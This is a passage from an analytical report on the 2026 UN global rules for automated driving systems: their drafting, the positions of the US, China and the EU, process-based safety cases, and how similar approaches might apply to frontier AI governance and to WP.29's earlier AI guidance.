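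The two versions had to stay aligned while dozens of people edited them. The drafting group made its changes to both at once, and in December 2025 Canada submitted a paper on aligning their provisions for assessing the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some type-approval language remained in the GTR until the last weeks. A proposal dated 10 June 2026, two weeks before the vote, replaced references to the approval authority and its designated technical service in one paragraph with the word "assessment", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

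This small change matters because the old wording gave a task to a body that doesn't exist in the United States. The new wording doesn't specify who does the assessing, so it could be a German authority before a vehicle is sold or an American regulator years afterward. The same proposal clarified that a group of provisions on track tests applies when somebody conducts or requires such tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. A government that doesn't test vehicles before sale can presumably skip those provisions.

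Governments used to do this sort of editing separately. Australia's Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 107/00*, a consultation draft on emergency lane keeping, reproduces a text written for type approval and lists the words to change. "Technical Service" becomes "Testing Facility", and phrases such as "with the consent of the Type Approval Authority" are deleted. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals. In January 2026 its delegate welcomed the driverless rules' allowance for this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). When each country edits a text by itself, the versions can diverge. The twin instruments let the drafters make the changes once, with both sides present.

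The link between the two systems is still incomplete. The drafters listed the mutual recognition provisions for later review, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They are still writing a guidance document that will serve both instruments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Six co-chairs and what they wanted

The drafting group had six co-chairs, three from parties to the 1958 Agreement (the European Commission, Japan and the United Kingdom) and three from countries outside it (the United States, China and Canada). Neither certification system therefore had a majority among the co-chairs. China, Germany and the United States had jointly led the earlier group on functional requirements, so Chinese and American officials had years of practice running meetings together.

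According to GlobalAutoRegs, in May 2026 the experts from Canada, China, Japan, the United States, the Commission and OICA described deliberate efforts to ensure "geographical balance and shared ownership". Shared ownership also lets each government claim credit for the result at home. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) credits China with leading the drafting of the core contents and submitting dozens of proposals on driving behaviour, the interface with users, and testing. China is named on 13 of the drafting papers from 2025, half as many as Britain. It may have contributed more in other years or in discussion, but the claim that it led seems overstated.

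The speeches at the adoption were warm and are little evidence of what each government wanted. The governments' laws and industries are better evidence, though what follows is partly inference.

Europe got a text close to the law it already had. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already required a safety management system and documents showing that the driving system was free of unreasonable risk. The EU also has a general interest in spreading such rules because, according to the European Commission (2025), they help exports by letting European manufacturers design to one set of regulations, knowing that other parties will recognise their products.

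Japan's carmakers sell heavily in both America and Europe, so two diverging texts would have cost them more than most. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a benchmark, a careful and competent human driver, in almost the same words as the UN text, but Britain still needed detailed technical rules to go with it. Canada mostly follows American practice, and its market is too small for foreign manufacturers to design vehicles around separate Canadian rules. At the January meeting, Canada's delegate promised to support monitoring of how countries implement the rules.

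China has a fast-growing industry to regulate and wants a say in the rules its exporters will face abroad. In the first two months of 2026, 69% of new passenger cars had combined driver assistance, ten percentage points more than a year earlier, according to government figures reported in a Chinese business daily (刘, 2026, *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标*). In December 2025 China conditionally approved the first two Level 3 models, which still need a driver ready to take over. The ministry in charge says it wants international and domestic standards to advance each other.

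The American position is harder to reconstruct. In January the American delegate called the group's work useful for industry and consumers and said her government was proud of it. But Sidley notes that the Department of Transportation describes its own measures on automated vehicles as part of "a race with China to out-innovate". SAFE (2026), an American energy-security group, told NHTSA that automated driving was becoming a key arena in the global race to set AI standards. A government that thinks this way has a reason to join the drafting group even if it never adopts the result, since staying out would leave the text to Europe and China. Taking part also carried little risk, because a GTR doesn't bind the United States.

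### What a yes vote commits a government to

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes only an expectation that, after a vote for a GTR, each party will begin to incorporate "parts or all" of the text. Regulation No. 185 has more force, because the parties that apply it must accept one another's approvals.

| Government | Approves vehicles before sale? | Must accept foreign approvals under the new rules? | Position in early December 2026 |
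|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Preparing voluntary guidance and separate tests of its own |
| Canada | No | No | Co-chairs the workshop on implementation |
| China | Yes | No | Has drafted a more detailed mandatory standard |
| EU | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 if it applies No. 185 | Has had its own rules since 2022 |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Co-chairs the workshop on implementation |
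| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Links the workshop with the drafting group, alongside China |

By backing both instruments, Europe exposed itself to more competition than China did. A Chinese company could get a driverless car approved by the Dutch or German authority, and Japan would have to accept that approval. European companies have no equivalent route into China, which keeps the right to test and approve everything itself.

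The exposure is limited because approval covers only whether a vehicle meets the technical rules. Countries still decide through their own traffic laws whether and where it may drive itself on public roads, and in March 2026 OICA asked WP.29 for more harmonisation on this point. Import duties are also unaffected.

### American rules after the American vote

NHTSA published the draft GTR for comment on 23 January 2026, the last day of the meeting at which GRVA approved it. The notice, signed two days earlier, listed GRVA's approval for the spring. Americans therefore had thirty days to comment on a draft that the working party had already sent on, although the government could still use their comments to decide its vote in June. NHTSA asked whether the requirements were feasible and useful, whether they conflicted with existing American standards, how they would affect innovation and what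 data supported or challenged them.

After voting for the GTR, the United States took a different course in its domestic rulemaking. The day after the vote, Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reported a proposal to stop requiring a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. In July, NHTSA asked for comments on how it should exempt automated vehicles from existing standards so they can be used commercially (*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026). Both measures would remove obstacles to driverless vehicles, and neither requires a safety case.

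Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, instead wants standards under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", he said in an interview reprinted in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans to define "behavioral competencies", the situations a driverless car must be able to handle, and to set a test for each. Morrison hopes to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The plan follows a run of failures by Waymo's robotaxis, which drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

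Morrison's demand for certainty follows from self-certification. An American manufacturer needs a rule that it can check itself against. A braking test with a maximum stopping distance meets that need, but a safety case doesn't, because its conclusion is a matter of judgement. The twin instruments didn't solve this problem. Taking the approval authority out of the GTR's wording let the United States vote for the text, but a company still couldn't self-certify against a safety case.

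The GTR may still reach American companies as voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a docket on new guidance, which may include chapters on safety management systems, safety cases, validation and monitoring after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those are also the main headings in NHTSA's summary of the draft GTR. Comments close on 31 July 2027, about when the first American progress report on the GTR is due.

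Even on small matters, the countries are coordinating only loosely. On 23 October NHTSA proposed rules for marker lamps, cyan lights that signal to other road users that a car is driving itself. According to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), the proposal generally follows international and industry standards but does not require manufacturers to fit the lamps. A week earlier, Japan had sent WP.29's lighting experts draft requirements that would make front and rear lamps mandatory and side lamps optional. Both are only proposals, so a common rule is still possible.

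Before the vote, Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not put the UN text into its own regulations. NHTSA has done nothing since June that contradicts that forecast.

### China's stricter standard

China has gone further towards making the text law. By late June 2026 its industry ministry had finished drafting a mandatory national standard for automated driving and had submitted it for approval. The standard covers all the core technical content of the GTR, 刘 reports, and adds to it in three areas:

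- It has more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, with a separate safety threshold for each.
- It has fuller provisions on training and informing users, to prevent misuse.
- It has a uniform set of test scenarios, on top of the GTR's combination of simulation, track tests and road tests.

The test scenarios matter most because they fill the gap left by the Geneva drafters' decision not to prescribe pass/fail tests. They make results comparable between manufacturers and give each company a clearer idea of what it must pass. However, manufacturers could prepare their cars for the known scenarios, a risk familiar from the old fuel test.

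The United States and China seem to have reached a similar view of the GTR for different reasons. The American regulator can't approve vehicles in advance, so it wants fixed tests that companies can use to certify themselves, while the Chinese ministry does approve them and wants fixed tests that apply to everyone. The two countries are writing those tests separately. UN News quotes an official who praised the regulation for "preventing fragmented national approaches", but if each large market adds its own scenarios, manufacturers will face different tests under the common framework.

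China will also require new vehicles with driver-assistance systems to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, according to Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*. A Chinese regulator can defend all three as safety measures, but they are the kinds of capabilities American officials fear in Chinese cars.

### The American ban on Chinese software

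While its delegates were finishing the GTR on automated driving systems, the United States was closing its market to Chinese versions of those systems. Its 2025 Connected Vehicle Rule bars cars whose wireless connections or automated driving systems come from companies linked to China or Russia. Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* explains the fear that a foreign government could use the software to spy on Americans or take control of cars remotely. The restrictions start to take effect in 2027.

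The rule also affects non-Chinese brands. Polestar, a Swedish company majority-owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely, is leaving the American market, although Volvo, which has the same owner, received authorisation to stay. Ford had to ask for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), published eight days before the UN vote. Ford's connectivity software is American, but workers in China install it.

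Congress may now make the ban permanent. CollisionWeek's *U.S. Lawmakers Reach Deal on Bill to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the Connected Vehicle Security Act announced a deal with leaders of both chambers on 2 December. Dautermann (2026) reports in *Foley Automotive Update* that the House of Representatives is due to vote in the week of 7 December. Defining a Chinese car has been one difficulty. Chinese shareholders own nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz, and ConsumerAffairs' *Automakers urge Congress to permanently ban Chinese vehicles* reports a senator's warning that a 15% limit on Chinese ownership could accidentally shut the company out.

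The Alliance for Automotive Innovation urged the government in February to vote for the GTR, and in September it asked Congress for a permanent ban on Chinese connected vehicles. Its members, including Toyota, Volkswagen, General Motors and Ford, sell in many countries and would like to reuse one set of safety evidence. They would also like to avoid competing with subsidised Chinese cars in America. The two requests are compatible because the 1998 Agreement does not govern market access, so a common technical rule does not require America to admit Chinese cars.

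No safety case could satisfy the supporters of the ban, because the GTR deals with whether a system drives safely and they are worried about who could control it. WP.29's cybersecurity regulation, No. 155, doesn't settle the matter either, because it binds only the parties to the 1958 Agreement that apply it and mainly covers outsiders breaking into a vehicle, whereas American officials distrust the supplier.

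### Russia keeps its vote

Russia belongs to both agreements and kept its place in each after invading Ukraine in February 2022. Neither treaty has a procedure for expelling a member. Russia did lose influence elsewhere in the UN system, failing to win re-election to the councils of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 2022 and the International Maritime Organization in 2023. But governments elect those councils, while every party to a vehicle agreement has a seat by right. In June 2026 Russia voted for the GTR alongside the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan, all of which had imposed sanctions on it.

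Russia's membership has had less practical effect since 2022. Most Western carmakers have left the country, and EU sanctions now prohibit the export of many kinds of car to it. In May 2022, with imported parts running short, the Russian government temporarily let manufacturers certify new cars without airbags or anti-lock brakes, though it continued to vote for international safety rules. Russia and its European neighbours are still legally required to recognise each other's approvals, but there is much less trade to which this duty could apply.

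### Real agreement, or agreement that costs nothing?

On a hopeful reading, the vote shows that rivals can agree on technical safety even when they agree on little else. Chinese and American officials shared the chair of the drafting group throughout the time Washington was shutting out Chinese car software, and neither government used its veto. They had a common interest, since neither country gains when the other's cars hit pedestrians. The cooperation has continued since the vote. In October 2026 experts met in Sydney to plan the next phase, NHTSA submitted a paper there on its guidance, and the drafting group arranged to meet in The Hague in December, the month of the vote in Congress.

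A sceptic would reply that the United States and China promised each other almost nothing. Neither has to admit the other's vehicles, accept its certificates or change a law it would rather keep. Russia's vote fits this reading well, because Russia lost nothing by voting with the many governments present that had sanctions on it. If the GTR had obliged the United States to accept Chinese approvals, the American delegation would surely have objected.

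The sceptical reading explains why governments voted for the text better than it explains why they put so much work into it. Governments don't usually send experts to 35 meetings in two years just to make a gesture. Some of that effort went into the UN Regulation, which has binding consequences in Europe and Japan. China's ministry also based a mandatory standard on the GTR, though it had no duty to do so. The depth of agreement therefore depends on which governments one compares. The EU, Japan and Britain are on course to accept one another's approvals, while China shares their core requirements but accepts only its own examination. The United States has so far adopted the GTR's vocabulary in voluntary guidance.

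Governments could copy this arrangement for AI by agreeing on one text about how developers document and test their safety work, without promising to admit foreign models. But the car negotiators could leave national security to other officials, because a vehicle's ability to stop for a school bus has no military value. An AI model's ability to find flaws in software is both a safety hazard and an asset to intelligence agencies, so rival governments would find it harder to discuss the hazard without touching on the intelligence uses.

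The common vehicle text may face its hardest test in Europe, where Chinese brands already sell cars. From January 2027, one of those brands could ask a European authority to approve a driverless model under Regulation No. 185. The other parties that apply the regulation would then have to accept an approval, including any that share the US government's suspicion of Chinese vehicle software.

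## What do process-based safety rules require, and can states apply them alike?

Regulation No. 185 uses process-based safety assurance, in which officials examine how a manufacturer finds, tests and manages risk instead of putting the product through fixed tests with a pass mark. A country that accepts a foreign approval also accepts another authority's judgement of a safety case, and the regulation gives that authority few numerical criteria. The value of the common text therefore depends on whether officials in different countries interpret it the same way.

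UN Regulation No. 157, the 2020 lane-keeping rule, still has many fixed limits. At 60 km/h the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must normally wait ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, and an inspector can measure both this delay and the following distance.

### What the 2026 rules require

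The 2026 rules cover any system that can perform the whole driving task, from a motorway feature that hands control back to the driver to a van with no driver's seat, so few limits would suit them all. Instead, the maker must declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. According to Sidley, the declaration must cover conditions including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. If a system can't continue and nobody can take over, it must bring the vehicle to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition, which AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) describes as a safe and controlled state.

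The requirements for behaviour within that domain are short and general. In the January draft, which Sidley quotes, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The system must also notice and react to whatever matters for the driving task, and must try to reduce the severity of any unavoidable crash. None of these requirements contains a number, and most of the figures are in the annexes. One figure is a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. The drafters removed the brackets around it only in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

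Five duties on the manufacturer replace the limits that an older regulation would set. The broadest is to run a safety management system, the organisation and procedures a company uses to control risk from development until the last vehicle is retired. The company must have the system audited periodically, both internally and by outsiders. An auditor might ask who can stop a release, how engineers record a newly found hazard, and whether anyone followed up on the last one.

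The maker must also write a safety case showing that any remaining risk is not "unreasonable". The rules don't define unreasonable risk as a rate of crashes or deaths, and they give no crash figure for the careful human driver they compare the system to. An approval authority reviews the case under the UN Regulation. Under the GTR, a designated assessor may review it, depending on the country, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

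The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover far more situations than a track, but its results are only as reliable as the software, so the maker has to show that its virtual tools meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). Officials who aren't convinced can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

After sale, the maker must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities. One reporting threshold is damage that requires the vehicle to be towed, although carmakers point out that a minor knock to a sensor can also leave an automated car undrivable. Monitoring would be more useful if it could detect danger before a crash. In October 2026 the European Commission showed the drafting group an analysis of driving recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored how well simple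 measures separated crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Those are good scores, but the recordings are of human drivers, and software may get into dangerous situations in other ways.

The fifth duty is to fit a device that records safety-related data, protects them from tampering and lets investigators read them in a standard format. Even the trigger for recording is hard to define for every vehicle. In May 2026 the carmakers and parts suppliers told the drafting group that several triggers used in lorries were unreliable signs of a crash, and that one of them, sudden deceleration, set off recording too easily.

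### A junction in simulation

In a hypothetical case, a company wants approval for a driverless delivery van that turns left across oncoming traffic at junctions without a left-turn signal. The van's declared domain is a city district with a 50 km/h limit, by day and night, in dry weather or rain. The company claims that the van makes this turn at least as safely as a careful and competent driver. As evidence, it offers 300,000 simulated turns without a collision, plus a few dozen turns on a track to show that the simulator is realistic.

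The assessor will probably begin with coverage, meaning whether the simulated turns include the situations the van will meet. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on coverage, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The guidance lists four things to consider together: the operating environment, the system's driving abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of the four is enough alone.

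Suppose the company has simulated oncoming cars at up to 60 km/h. The van needs five seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and a car at 60 km/h covers 83 metres in that time. At one junction a bend limits the van's view to 100 metres, so the turn looks safe. But a car at 90 km/h would cover 125 metres and reach the van unless its driver braked. Under the same text, one assessor might accept simulations up to 60 km/h because few people drive at 90 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Another, from a city where drivers race at night, might call such a car reasonably foreseeable and tell the company to simulate it or leave that junction out of the van's domain.

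They could also disagree about whether 300,000 turns are enough. When a test produces no failures, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about three divided by the number of trials, which here is one collision in 100,000 turns. If a careful human driver has one collision in a million such turns, the company would need about three million collision-free turns to show that its system is as safe. But there is no agreed collision rate for human drivers, and the company may have simulated unusually difficult turns, in which case a fair comparison would need fewer. An assessor trained in statistics might ask for ten times as much evidence as a colleague would consider enough.

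The simulator itself needs checking. If it predicts that the van will clear the lane with 2.0 seconds to spare, and the track test shows 1.7 seconds, the company has to explain why that error is tolerable. The assessor can then choose some scenarios as a confirmatory test. Under guidance that the European Commission proposed in April, these can lie inside the van's domain, at its edge or beyond it, and the assessor may run them in simulation if the tool can handle them. An authority short of money or track time might accept a test in the company's own simulator, while a stricter one would require a track test.

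An overly cautious van can also break the rules, which prohibit unreasonable disruption of traffic. Britain proposed guidance in April to clarify that ordinary interaction, such as waiting to make an unprotected turn, doesn't breach this rule even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. An assessor still has to decide how long a van may wait at a junction before the disruption becomes unreasonable.

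### What happened with cybersecurity and software updates

No authority has yet granted an approval under Regulation No. 185, so the best evidence of how officials apply such rules comes from Regulations 155 and 156, which took effect in January 2021. No. 155 requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system before it can have a vehicle type approved. The certificate lasts at most three years, and then the company needs a new assessment. For each type, the company must also identify the risks, protect against them and test the defences. An annex lists threats, such as an attack through the company's update servers, but the regulation doesn't specify how many tests are enough. No. 156 requires a similar certificate for how a company develops, records and delivers software updates.

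These rules affected which cars companies could sell. From July 2024 the EU applied No. 155 to every new car, including models designed before the rule existed. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there that year because its electronics didn't comply, but kept selling it elsewhere. Volkswagen dropped the small Up for a similar reason. A rule that only demanded paperwork would hardly have ended sales of a profitable car. These sales decisions don't show whether the rule made the remaining cars harder to hack.

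The authorities expected that they would interpret No. 155 differently. They had the task force's interpretation document to work from, and the regulation requires each authority to tell the others its assessment methods and criteria at least fourteen days before it first grants an approval based on them. Engineers added more detail in ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for automotive cybersecurity published in August 2021, and in a 2022 guideline for auditing it. The standard is voluntary, but it gives companies and auditors in different countries a common list of the work to expect.

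Some questions about what the rules mean stayed open for years. In September 2026, more than five and a half years after the rules took effect, GRVA adopted amendments on software identification and updates for both rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also approved a fourth supplement to No. 155 to clarify which cases the regulation covers. Outsiders can't tell how often two authorities reached different conclusions about similar companies, because the assessments are confidential.

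The EU has had a similar experience with its own rules for fully automated vehicles. In 2025, three years after the rules were adopted, the Commission's research centre published a second addendum on how to interpret them. The addendum, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), covers testing for approval and the operational design domain. EU countries needed this help even though they share a legislature and a court that can settle the meaning of a law. The countries in Geneva have no such court for vehicle rules.

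### The guidance document and the workshops

The forum's main remedy is a joint guidance and interpretation document for Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26. It explains terms, gives examples of suitable evidence and is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way. It creates no new obligations, so an authority can read a clause differently without breaching any.

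The April drafts show how hard the text was to write. The rules require "sufficient" tests of how a system hands control back to a person. The European Commission proposed defining "sufficient" by the scope of the tests and asking manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios. Its version removed references to the number of test users and to statistical methods for choosing that number. For another clause, on whether test users are representative, the Commission encouraged manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants. It also wanted them to recruit people other than their own engineers. The experts dropped one explanation because they hadn't fully explored how systems with and without a human fallback would differ, and they preferred not to speculate.

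Governments also disagreed about timing. At GRVA's meeting in May 2026, some wanted to finish the guidance early, while others thought that changing the schedule could jeopardise their national consultations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GRVA reviewed a revised text in September and sent it to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect on 30 January, so an authority could grant the first approvals with only the draft guidance available.

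The workshops on implementation were at an even earlier stage. GRVA established them in September, and the first met on 15 October. According to its minutes, that meeting confirmed the officers and invited participants to send in questions. Canada, France and Japan chair the workshops. The secretaries come from OICA, which represents the manufacturers being assessed, and the TÜV Association, which represents the organisations that assess them. The workshops can recommend interpretations of the rules and propose amendments, but they can't overrule an authority. GRVA also set up a task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios. If it leads authorities to share difficult cases, the two assessors at the junction might at least start from the same list of cases.

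Officials have also found faults in the rules themselves. On 30 September Britain reported that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. It asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it. When a requirement has no assessment instructions, assessors have to invent a method, and those in different countries will probably invent different ones. Other mistakes are only clerical. One annex of the GTR cites five wrong paragraph numbers, apparently because the drafters carried them over from the UN Regulation, whose sections are numbered differently. GRVA will consider the corrections in January 2027.

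The drafting group's list for the next two years has larger questions, including remote assistance, in which a person at a distance gives a vehicle information while the system keeps driving, and how large a software update must be before it needs a new assessment. British officials also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with lamps and tyres. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers without repeating the audit each time. But the officials warned that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that it could be unclear which of the two was legally responsible.

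### Does the approach certify paperwork?

Critics of process rules argue that a company can keep excellent records and still sell a dangerous product. The American carmakers' lobby made this point to NHTSA in February 2026, writing that process regulation "does not establish a safety performance floor" and depends on the judgement of the people involved.

Britain has long experience of the benefits and failures of safety cases. It made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people and the investigation found that detailed rules had let operators comply without thinking about their own hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the company had left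 about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. People working on the case had assumed from the start that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe, and an independent adviser had endorsed the work without examining it properly. Outside review therefore doesn't solve the problem if the reviewer reads only the summary.

The 2026 rules give some protection against this, because assessors can order their own tests and crash reports may later contradict a safety case. For collisions during the maker's own testing, guidance proposed by SAE, the engineering society, would require the maker to analyse the root cause and, if its system contributed, show before approval what it changed. These checks work only if the authority has staff who can use them.

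A fixed test can also certify the wrong thing, as the old fuel test did. Process rules last longer, too. Regulation No. 155 has applied to new kinds of attack without a rewrite because it requires companies to look for them. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads the university's research on safe autonomy, describes the safety case and learning from deployed vehicles as a departure from traditional vehicle rules.

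Process rules also suit governments with different legal systems, up to a point, since officials can read a safety case before sale or ask for it after an accident. However, the same document may receive months of scrutiny in one country and none in another. States can therefore adopt the same rules fairly easily, but to apply them alike they need shared cases, joint audits and a way to find out when assessors disagree. By late 2026 the forum had only begun work on shared cases.

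### Frontier AI: company frameworks and public rules

AI developers already use much of this vocabulary. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities a model might acquire, set thresholds for them and describe the safeguards the company will add if a model crosses one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish such frameworks. A framework resembles a safety management system, except that the company writes the standard, judges its own compliance and can revise the standard at will.

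Public rules now cover some of this ground.

| Rule | What the company must produce | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Audited safety management system and a safety case | An approval authority and its technical service, before sale |
| Company safety framework | Thresholds and safeguards of its own choice | The company, with any outsiders it invites |
| EU code of practice (safety chapter) | A framework, a report on each model and incident reports | The EU's AI Office, with independent evaluators for many models |
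| California's 2025 frontier AI act | A published framework, a report on each model and incident reports | The state attorney general, who can sue |

The EU code comes closest to the vehicle rules. A signatory must tell the AI Office, by about the time it releases a model, which risks it considered, how it tested for them and why it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This is a safety case in most respects, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and the AI Office doesn't issue a certificate. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

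California's act applies its main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must follow the framework they publish or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but the act as signed in 2025 didn't require them to hire any.

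Audit laws in Illinois and California address that gap by having an outsider examine what a company does. Experience with vehicles suggests that an AI auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests in its framework, that the right person signed the release and that nobody quietly lowered a threshold. Without a common standard, though, the auditor would have no basis for saying that the original threshold was too high, so two companies could each pass an audit while taking very different risks.

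OpenAI went a step further in September 2026 by proposing safety cases for training runs. Vehicle rules require the safety case before sale because an unfinished car in a factory endangers few people. An AI model can cause harm while the developer is still training or testing it, if it can run programs and reach a network. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes several ways to argue that an AI system is safe, the simplest being that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, but a developer can't test a model's abilities before training it. Before a run, the developer would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models and on the strength of its containment, then test the model repeatedly as training progressed. An assessor would also need the power to stop the run, because otherwise the safety case would only record what the company had expected.

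### What an AI safety case would lack

The assessors at the junction disagreed about a great deal, but they agreed that the aim was to avoid a collision. AI regulators agree less about which harms to prevent. The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks. California's act covers similar ground on three of them but leaves out harmful manipulation. It also counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A safety case that is complete under California's act could therefore be incomplete under the EU code.

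Vehicle makers can also limit what they have to show by declaring where the system works, such as a city district with a 50 km/h limit. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, because its users decide what to do with it. A developer can prohibit some uses and try to block them, but it then has to show that the block holds against people who try to get round it, whereas other drivers rarely try to make a vehicle crash. British officials found it hard to divide responsibility between a supplier and a carmaker, and dividing it is harder for AI, since thousands of companies may build products on one model.

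The careful human driver is a vague benchmark, but people make the same left turns as automated cars, and statisticians could in principle count their collisions. For a model that answers questions about dangerous viruses, the closest comparison may be how much further a person could get with the model than with a search engine and a textbook. Governments haven't agreed how much added help is too much. For a model that can find software flaws faster than any person, a human standard is of little use in judging the danger.

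AI evaluators also have no equivalent of a test track. A simulated turn is credible because an engineer can repeat it with a real van and measure the difference. Evaluators can watch a model attack a practice network, but they can't let it attack a real hospital to see whether the exercise predicted the result. They also can't calibrate a warning sign against 1,402 catastrophes, since no such record exists. Data on smaller incidents could partly substitute if developers reported them in a common form. Until then, an assessor reading an AI safety case has to take on trust much of the link between the test and the real danger.

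## How have UN vehicle and product-rule bodies handled AI so far?

Automated driving systems rely heavily on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by engineers. WP.29 has therefore had to consider AI as a car component, like brakes and tyres. In June 2018 its secretariat presented a first discussion paper, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2018), which the forum passed to a task force on testing automated vehicles. More than eight years later, the only document WP.29 has adopted on AI itself is non-binding.

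### Definitions first

GRVA began discussing AI in December 2020. The Russian expert's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) classed AI as software, a design feature of a vehicle, and proposed that WP.29 write no design requirements for it. Vehicle regulators often reason this way. A brake regulation, for example, sets how quickly a car must stop and lets the manufacturer choose the metal.

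Other delegations wanted guidance, but not necessarily on the same topics. In autumn 2021 the secretariat circulated a draft based on their statements, and the American expert asked whether it would become a note, a report or a guidance document. The British expert pointed out that AI could affect emissions as well as driving. SAE and Canada wanted definitions before any guidance, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence*.

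GRVA held an online workshop on definitions on 18 March 2022. UNECE (2022) told participants that they would discuss the role of regulations only "if time is available". OICA led the paper on definitions that followed, according to Serafino Abate's slides for OICA, *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI*. In September 2023 OICA presented GRVA with a draft resolution on AI that it had prepared with the secretariat's help, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

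Four years after the workshop, the experts still defined AI differently. In April 2026, a working group's draft covered only neural networks trained by machine learning. Two days earlier, OICA and CLEPA had proposed a much wider definition, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises as systems that perform tasks requiring human intelligence.

The difference matters, for example, for an emergency braking function that has to distinguish a pedestrian from a plastic bag. An engineer could write the rule by hand, have a program derive a decision tree (a chain of yes/no questions) from recorded data, or train a neural network. The forum hasn't ruled on such cases, so the table gives only one reading of the definitions.

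| Definition of AI | Hand-written rule | Decision tree learned from data | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate's slides: methods that build and apply a model for predefined tasks | Probably not AI | AI | AI |
| Working group's draft, April 2026 | Not AI | Not AI | AI |
| OICA and CLEPA, April 2026 | Arguably AI | AI | AI |

Under the narrow definition, a manufacturer could avoid AI guidance by using another kind of machine learning. The wide definition could cover ordinary software that engineers have assessed for decades. Carmakers were presumably willing to propose the wide definition because the document imposes no duties.

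### A resolution becomes "considerations"

In November 2023 WP.29 had to decide what status to give OICA's draft. OICA and SAE supported a proposal to make it Mutual Resolution No. 5, which would have covered both vehicle treaties, because this would make the text more visible. Canada wanted more discussion. In January 2024 GRVA replaced the word "resolution" in the title with "guidance document". By March, Canada and the European Commission were arguing that WP.29 need not endorse the text, since it would keep changing with the technology. WP.29 adopted it in June 2024 as UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024).

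The industry had shaped the text from the start and wanted it to have more official weight than some governments would give it. Most of the recommendations placed few demands on manufacturers, who were advised to consider safety, security, the environment and society when using AI, validate their systems before deployment, and respect data-protection rules.

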